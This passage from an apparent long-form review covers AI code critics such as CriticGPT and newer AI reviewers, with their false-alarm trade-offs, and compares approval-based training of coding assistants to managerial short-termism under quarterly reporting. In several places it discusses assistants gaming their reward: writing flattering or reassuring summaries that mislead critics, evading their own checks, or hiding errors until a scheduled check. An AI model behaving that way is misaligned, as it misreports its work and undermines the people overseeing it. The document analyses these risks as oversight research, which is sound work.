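OpenAI tested AI critics on summaries before testing them on code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. One summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

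The team also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could describe the flaws. Making models larger did not clearly close the gap between these two abilities, so the models probably detected some flaws that they did not describe. If a critic reports no flaws in a patch, that is only limited evidence that the patch is sound.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to criticise code. Rewarding good critiques is difficult if annotators can't tell whether a reported bug is real, so the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The team asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code,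 already knowing about the inserted bugs. The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT also reviewed code. They typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own. The 63% is the better guide to ordinary use because CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted bugs. However, the test included only ChatGPT mistakes that a person had already caught.

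CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so more often than people did. To control this, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c produces longer critiques, which contain more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

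The critic also found faults in work that annotators had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second annotators who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the 24% figure counts only answers the critic had flagged, and some annotators may have believed problems the critic invented.

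McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the improved judgements. They say the ideal test would compare assistants trained with and without critics, but that this was too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs in the training data leads to a better assistant, and warn that a critic could also introduce consistent new errors.

### What AI reviewers find now

CriticGPT read short, isolated pieces of code, but its successors can search a whole project and run programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It checks every pull request inside the company, and programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

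Anthropic runs a similar tool on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, while people still decide what to approve. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true false-alarm rate could be higher, since a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. None of these figures shows how many defects the reviewers missed.

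To measure what AI reviewers miss, researchers need code with known defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A programmer who judged it by its comments would think it a good reviewer and could not tell which bugs it had missed.

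*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 open-source pull requests. Each contained a bug, which human reviewers had caught before merging in half the cases and missed in the rest, where it had to be fixed later. Counting only its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The best average across the two halves rose from 47.7% to 71.9% over about five months of model releases.

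Most of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from differences in the models they tested. Both teams tested GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, and in each study it found about a third of the bugs that reviewers had missed.

Neither study included pull requests without a bug, so neither could measure how often the reviewers would object to correct code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both missed bugs and objections to correct code in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They gave three Claude models 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones, all of which had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests.

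| Reviewer and test | Defects found | False alarms on sound code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, bugs that people missed (Pereira and colleagues) | 34% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5, bugs that people caught (Yang and colleagues) | 80% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5, bugs that people missed (Yang and colleagues) | 64% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, patches that pass ordinary tests (Shen and colleagues) | 55% | 6% |

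The 55% may be too low. When the team later used an AI model to check, it found that 32 of the 55 "wrong" patches lacked behaviour the original request had not called for, so accepting some of them may have been correct. Also, two of the three researchers work for a company whose product reviews code this way.

The results give qualified support to the claim that AI critics find defects that approvers miss. But the studies only include bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and bugs that nobody has noticed could be harder for critics to find too. AI scans of existing code give some evidence about these unnoticed bugs. In the curl project, scans found vulnerabilities that years of human review had missed, though most of the findings from one scan were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

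### One flag in eight

Even if an AI critic flags only a small share of sound changes, most of its flags can be false alarms when severe defects are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes hide a severe defect, and the critic catches 70% of them but also flags 10% of the sound changes. It then flags 14 defective changes and 98 sound ones.

| | Severe defect | No severe defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
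| Flagged | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 112 flags are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 49 times as many sound changes as defective ones. The flags are still very informative, because a flagged change has a 12.5% chance of containing a severe defect, compared with 0.7% for an unflagged one.

Whether a flag is worth checking depends on what a real defect would cost. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

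P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If checking a flag takes 20 minutes and a false alarm does no further harm, a flag that is right one time in eight is worth checking when a real defect would do more harm than losing 160 minutes. Almost any severe defect would do that much harm. But checking all 112 flags takes 37 hours, and the approver has to spend that time now to avoid losses that may come later or fall on customers.

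A hurried approver may also give up on the flags early, since there is a 51% chance that the first five are all false. One developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that "you get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues".

Suppose the approver would find half of the 20 defects, or 10, without a critic. An approver who checks every flag and reads the other changes as carefully as before finds the 14 flagged defects and half of the remaining six, or 17 in total. An approver who checks only a third of the flags and doesn't read the unflagged changes finds fewer than five, which is worse than having no critic. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for this reason.

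Reducing false alarms improves the flags much more than catching more defects does.

| Defects per 1,000 changes | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 10% | 14 | 98 | 13% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 51% |
| 110 | 70% | 10% | 77 | 89 | 46% |

OpenAI therefore let its reviewer miss some real defects to make its comments more reliable. The bottom row shows that the same critic's warnings are much more believable when the problem is common, such as careless code in one patch in nine, than when it is rare.

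If 2% of changes were defective, about one in six of Claude Opus 5.5's flags would be correct at the rates Shen and colleagues measured. This estimate is very rough because the false-alarm rate comes from two mistakes on 35 correct patches. The true share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 6% to 41%.

The benefit of AI review also depends on how many comments the approver reads. Claude Opus 5 wrote about seven comments on each pull request whose bug had escaped human review. Its top comment identified the bug in 36% of cases, and at least one of its top five did in 64%. An approver who has time only for the top comment therefore misses nearly half of the bugs that the top five would identify. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The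 time needed to read several comments may be part of the reason, but teams with the most trouble may also be the most likely to adopt AI review.

False alarms do less harm when a developer uses the critic in training. If each flag deducts one point from the assistant's score, a sound patch loses 0.1 points on average and a defective one loses 0.7. The assistant still learns to avoid the defect, however rare it is, and nobody has to read the flags. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks in training for much the same reason. The argument fails if the false alarms follow a pattern. A critic that always flags an unusual but safe way of storing passwords would train the assistant to stop using it.

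### Blind spots in common

A second reviewer helps most when it misses different defects from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects, both will miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they always miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are close to this worst case, because they share training data and rewards.

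*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work written by Claude, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

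A model can sometimes improve its own work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that a second look had opposite effects on two coding assistants, helping OpenAI's Codex but not Claude. The suggested explanation is that Claude, before submitting its draft, had caught most of what a reviewer could find.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's work, but concede they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

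An author's inaccurate description of the code can also mislead critics. In one task from the Selenium project, a comment and the pull request's description both described the intended behavior, but the code did something else. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested approved it. The agents mostly read code, and ran it in only about 8% of their steps. If training on approval has taught an assistant to write more reassuring summaries, those summaries may mislead the critic as well as the owner.

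Human approval also shapes AI critics. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques, and OpenAI cites positive reactions to its current reviewer as an early sign of success. The best feature of CriticGPT's method is the inserted bugs, which gave raters firmer evidence than their own impressions. However, contractors can insert only bugs they can think of and describe. For example, they can duplicate a password check but can't insert a future change to the password rules.

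### Delayed, diffuse and rare costs

A critic that reads the whole project can see the duplicated code behind Patch A's later maintenance, but whether it objects depends on its instructions. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to treat remarks about complexity as feedback. Those rules would not have let a reviewer reject Patch A for duplication. People were also better than the AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems in CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues' set of pull requests. A developer could change the instructions, but the critic still can't tell from the code whether the shop will replace the page in six months, so it would do better to ask the owner than to guess.

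The code contains less evidence of diffuse costs. A critic that can read a library's documentation might notice that Patch A uses the library in an unintended way, although failures to account for how an outside library behaves were among the mistakes in CRBugBench. The critic can't see how many confused bug reports the library's maintainers already receive, and it couldn't learn about a lost visit to their website by reading more.

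Feedback on critics also discourages comments about such losses. Outside maintainers lose 15 more under Patch A than under Patch B. If the owner loses 2 by checking a comment about the library, the comment is worth 13 to everyone together but −2 to the owner, who may well press thumbs-down. A critic trained on those reactions would learn to leave the comment out. The developer can prevent this by counting strangers' losses in the "cost saved" when deciding what to reward, but the owner would then receive comments that mainly benefit other people.

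Critics help most with rare, severe losses, if the cause is already in the code. A critic can point out a security hole at delivery, even if no attacker finds it for years. The AI reviewers in CRBugBench found severe bugs more easily than minor ones, and did better than people had on the severe ones. Suppose Patch A's whole breach risk comes from holes that a critic catches 70% of the time. The expected cost of a breach falls from 40 to 12 if the owner checks and fixes everything the critic flags, but only to 31 if the owner checks a third of the flags. Like security tests at delivery, critics can't detect flaws that arise later.

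### A trial that would settle the matter

To test whether critics improve approval at delivery, a company could show reviewers an AI critique on a random subset of pull requests. It would plant defects of each type, such as a duplicated check, a misused library and a security hole, and remove them before release. The main measure would be the share of planted defects that reviewers approved with and without the critique. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a similar test with planted defects, comparing AI reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an independent one.

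If reviewers approve 50% of defective changes without a critic and 35% with one, the company would need about 170 defective changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Defects should be rare, because reviewers who see one every hour will start looking for them. If one in 50 pull requests is defective, each group needs about 8,500 pull requests, which only a large company could supply.

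The trial should also measure reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which showing reviewers AI-written fixes made reviews take 5.5% longer, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when reviewers had to click to see the fixes.

To test whether critics lead to better assistants, a developer would have to run the comparison that McAleese and colleagues could not afford. It would train two copies of an assistant, one on judgements that annotators made with a critic and one on judgements made without. The annotators without a critic should get extra time worth as much as the critic costs to run, since otherwise the trial would partly measure the effect of extra spending. The developer could then compare the two copies' hidden costs using the security tests and timed changes from the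 proposed trial of different weights on acceptance. The maintainers of the libraries involved would also record the extra work that reached them. The developer should not use the critic to score the results, because it would probably miss the same flaws it missed in training.

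## What quarterly targets did to managers' long-term choices

Companies were judging managers on early results long before developers began training AI assistants on approval, and economists have decades of data on how the managers responded. Companies listed on US stock markets publish their results every three months. Financial analysts forecast the profit beforehand, and the share price often drops if a company misses the forecast. A manager can meet the forecast by running the business better, or by cutting spending that would pay off later, such as staff training. Economists call sacrificing later value for early results short-termism or managerial myopia.

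Unlike a thumbs-up, a share price is already a forecast of the company's long-run profits. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why a manager who wants a high share price might therefore have no reason to neglect the future. If a company announces a modernisation that will pay off in ten years, the price can rise at once, so even a shareholder who sells next week gains from it.

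### Borrowing from next year when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers may neglect the future even if investors are fully rational. In his model, a manager can raise this year's profit by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Investors see the profit but not the cut. They use it to predict later profits, because part of any change in profit usually lasts. After reporting, the manager sells some of their shares at the market price and keeps the rest.

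The manager goes on borrowing until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα₀/r)

Here b is the amount borrowed, c′(b) is what the last unit borrowed costs next year, r is the yearly discount rate, and α₀ is the share of an unexpected change in profit that investors expect to last.

Suppose cutting client service adds 100 to this year's profit and takes 120 from next year's. Investors who don't know about the cut expect 20 of the extra 100 to recur every year (α₀ = 0.2), which is worth 20/0.1 = 200 today at a discount rate of r = 10%. To keep the figures simple, the table treats the manager as owning the whole company. The manager sells 5% of their shares (π = 5%) at the higher price and so gains 10.

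| | An owner who never sells | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit this year | 100 | 100 |
| Gain on shares sold | 0 | 10 |
| Next year's loss, in today's money | −109 | −104 |
| Total | −9 | 6 |

The manager therefore makes the cut and, by the formula, keeps cutting until the last unit costs 1.27 next year, whereas an owner who never sells would stop at 1.10. So the manager turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 27%, although 10% would be enough.

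Investors in the model expect the borrowing and correct for it when they value the company. If they assume that every manager borrows 100 and one manager stops, that company's profit is 100 lower than usual. Investors still subtract the 100 they expect, and they conclude that the business has got worse. So every manager keeps borrowing. From the second year, each company gains 100 from that year's borrowing and loses 120 from the previous year's, even though nobody is wrong about its value.

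The same reasoning applies to a reward model. Suppose annotators know that assistants write flattering summaries of their own code, so they mark every output down by the same amount. The gap between any two scores stays the same, and RLHF uses only the gaps, so a flattering summary still earns as much extra reward as before. Their suspicion helps only if they can tell how exaggerated a particular summary is.

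Stein expected managers to sacrifice mainly what investors can't see. A new factory appears in the accounts, but extra attention to clients looks like an ordinary running cost. He expected less pressure on start-ups, because investors can't predict much about their future from current profits. He also explained why a rise in the share price after an investment announcement doesn't disprove myopia. A myopic manager who insists on a 27% return announces only excellent projects, so investors are right to welcome the news.

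Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) reaches a related conclusion with a model that has no share price. An employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Strong pay for a measured task draws effort away from the others, as it did from hidden robustness in the example with 10 units of effort. If the tasks compete for the employee's effort and the employee will do a reasonable job without a bonus, the best contract may tie pay only weakly to the measure, or pay a flat wage, even when the measure is accurate. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growing faster and earning higher profit margins as this kind of problem.

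### What managers say and what they cut

In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 78% of about 400 executives said they would give up at least a little long-term value to smooth profits from one period to the next. More than half also said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the quarter's forecast. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's proposal to let companies report half-yearly, cites the 78% figure.

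These answers show that managers know about the trade-off, so ignorance doesn't explain their choices. It's unclear how much value they give up, since a "small" sacrifice could be very small. Some ways of meeting a target also change little except the accounts. For example, the shoe company Caleres once met its forecast by reducing an inventory reserve and assuming an unrealistically high return on its pension fund (Cato Institute, 2020).

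Companies often pay executives in shares that they cannot sell until the shares vest, some years later. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that spending on research and equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. The company also tended to issue more optimistic profit guidance in those quarters.

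This is fairly persuasive because boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates were unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities. A board could have timed vesting to match the expected end of a big project, but doing so regularly would have taken unusual foresight. In the terms of Stein's model, vesting raises π for a few months. The study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how much value companies lose by it, because some of the postponed projects may have gone ahead a quarter later.

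Between 1950 and 1970, US companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compared the change in investment at companies that began reporting more often with the change over the same period at companies that did not.

Investment fell at the companies that reported more often. In the Fuqua School of Business' *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, Vashishtha puts the fall at about 1.5% of total assets a year, roughly a sixth of the 9% or so that these companies had invested annually on average. The Cato Institute quotes a larger estimate from the same research, 1.7% of assets or 22% of investment.

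Kraft and colleagues consider myopia a better explanation for the fall in investment than closer scrutiny stopping managers from wasting money. Less waste should have made the companies more efficient, but their efficiency and sales growth later declined. The fall in investment doesn't fit Stein's model perfectly, because he thought managers were least likely to sacrifice capital spending. The evidence is also about companies of more than fifty years ago.

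### Britain's experiment and the long-run record

The United Kingdom required companies to report quarterly from 2007 to 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no significant change in companies' investment when the requirement began. Companies that stopped reporting quarterly after it ended did not invest noticeably more than those that continued. According to Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), fewer than 10% of companies stopped.

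This is good evidence that changing the rule did little, but weaker evidence that quarterly pressure is harmless, because most British companies kept reporting every quarter after the rule ended. Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) attributes this to investors who wanted frequent reports. The few companies that stopped did so by choice, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The British rule also allowed a short written update without full accounts. Such an update need not include an earnings figure that could fall short of a forecast, which may be why the British rule had less effect than the older American ones.

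In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), Steven Kaplan makes a broader case against the critics, who have complained about American short-termism since around 1980. If companies had been neglecting good long-term projects all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits were close to record highs. Venture capitalists, who can wait years for a return, should have earned exceptional returns from the projects that listed companies neglected, but they have not done so consistently. Investors also pay high prices for companies relative to current profits, which would be odd if they cared only about the next quarter.

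Kaplan's argument makes it hard to believe that short-termism has ruined American companies in general. But profits can also be high because competition is weak, they might have been higher still with more investment, and they leave out costs that fall on other people. His evidence is compatible with the vesting study if managers cut investment slightly in particular quarters and most companies can absorb the loss. Approved code could similarly be sound on average but do real damage in the cases where the temptation was strongest.

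### The American proposal for half-yearly reports

The United States is now reconsidering quarterly reports. The SEC required some companies to publish quarterly sales figures from 1946 to 1953, introduced half-yearly reports in 1955 and replaced them with quarterly ones in 1970. President Trump suggested returning to half-yearly reports in his first term. The SEC asked for public comments in December 2018 but did not propose a change, and the idea came up again in September 2025.

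On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting about 6,000 companies each file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Companies that switched would still file a yearly report and announce certain important events as they happened. Willkie's *Half-Time Reports* (2026) notes the proposal's "conservative" estimate that about 20% of the companies might switch, although the SEC also says it can't quantify the number.

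JPMorgan Chase and other large companies support letting public companies opt out of quarterly reports. McGee, Gillison and Sen, in *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*, describe the supporters' argument that quarterly reporting is expensive and encourages short-termism. The SEC accepts that less frequent reports could reduce the pressure for quick results, but doubts that they would change decisions about projects that pay off in five or ten years. It adds that executive pay and companies' own profit forecasts may matter more than the reporting cycle.

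The proposal may also leave most of the pressure in place, according to a group of accounting academics in *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting with Semiannual* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Companies usually announce their profits in a press release before they file the quarterly form. In a study of filings from 1996 to 2006, about 80% of quarterly forms came after such an announcement, and share prices barely reacted to those forms. A company that stopped filing the form could continue the press releases, and its managers would have the same forecasts to meet. The academics support letting companies choose how often to report, partly because no single frequency suits them all.

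Investors who oppose the change worry about finding problems late. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) argues in a letter that with fewer reports, investors would take longer to notice a trend. The SEC acknowledges that poor decisions could grow into bigger problems before investors react. It also describes an externality. One company's report helps investors judge its competitors, but the company has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding how often to report.

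Comments closed on 6 July, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the SEC received more than 5,000. The SEC's page for the rule, last updated on 31 July, still describes it as a proposal. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) says final rules on some of the agency's major projects should come in early 2027.

### What the remedies would mean for an assistant

Deferred pay makes executives wait before they can sell their shares, which lowers π in Stein's model. Halving π from 5% to 2.5% would reduce the return that the manager in the example demands from 27% to 18%, and a manager who could never sell would demand the proper 10%. But executives value money they may not receive for years at less than its full amount, so they will ask for more of it.

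The equivalent for an assistant is hindsight feedback, in which the developer holds back part of the reward until the code has been in use for a while. The vesting study suggests that the whole reward should not depend on one date. If an assistant earned all of it when its code was a year old, training would favour code that lasts exactly a year, and could even favour hiding errors until then. Checking the code at several dates, some of them random, would weaken both incentives.

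A clawback lets a company take back pay it has already given. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, listed companies must recover executive bonuses based on accounts they later had to correct, whether or not the executive was at fault. This discourages false accounts, but an executive who cuts staff training and accurately reports the resulting profit keeps the bonus.

Clawbacks also do little to discourage managers from risking rare, severe losses, because a company can't take back more than it paid. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 100 for choosing Patch A or 80 for Patch B, and loses all of it if there is a breach. With breach risks of 1% for A and 0.1% for B, the expected bonus is 99 for A and about 80 for B, so the manager still picks A. If the manager instead had to pay the full loss of 4,000, the expected payoff would be 60 for A and 76 for B, so the manager would pick B, as in the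 original login example.

Hardly any manager could pay a penalty as large as the loss they caused, but a developer can give an assistant one that large. If an approved patch later leads to a breach, the developer can replace the patch's good score with a very bad one. This corrects the incentive if somebody notices the breach and traces it to the patch, although a few enormous penalties can also make training erratic.

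Less frequent reporting, like judging an assistant's work by the finished feature instead of each edit, removes only some of the temptation to delay costs. A manager who reports quarterly can gain by moving a cost from March to April. Half-yearly reports put both months in the same period, so that move no longer helps, but moving a cost from June to July still does. Similarly, judging a login page after a week would count the faults that appear in that week but miss next year's repairs. The developer would also learn of problems later, as investors fear they would with less frequent reporting.

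Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, weaker incentives, may be the easiest to copy. A developer can reduce the weight on users' acceptance and rely more on what the model learned elsewhere. Like a flat wage, this works only if the assistant already does the unmeasured work reasonably well.

### Where managers and models differ

Managers expect to need other jobs later, and a reputation for leaving problems behind can keep them from getting one. This gives them a reason to care about results that appear after their bonus is paid. But career concerns can also lead managers to conceal bad news, according to research cited by the SEC. An assistant's training includes neither influence unless the developer builds it into the reward.

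Managers can also respond to a rule before anyone applies it, so a new clawback policy may change an executive's behavior even if the company never uses it. Reinforcement learning changes a model only through the rewards it actually receives. If none of the patches in training leads to a recorded breach, a penalty of 4,000 for breaches has no effect, however clearly the developer has defined it. The developer can still tell the model about the risk in written instructions, but rare losses are harder to teach by reward than the experience of companies would suggest.

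Stein's manager works out how investors will react and chooses to mislead them. Training an AI model requires no such calculation or motive, because it makes outputs that score well more common. The model also can't refuse as an executive might. In the survey, 22% of executives did not say they would sacrifice long-term value for smoother profits, and some of them might still be unwilling if their company tightened its targets. A model has only the habits it learned from other training, and enough pressure from the reward can change those too.

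Investors lose their own money when they overvalue a company, so they have good reason to look for hidden cuts, though they can't prevent them all. An annotator who overrates a patch usually loses nothing. This suggests that approval at delivery could distort an assistant's work more than share prices distort a manager's. But the corporate figures, such as the fall of a sixth in investment in the 1950s and 1960s, can't show how much less robust an assistant's code would become. Developers could measure that directly with the proposed trial of different weights on acceptance, whereas economists have had to wait for governments to change the rules.
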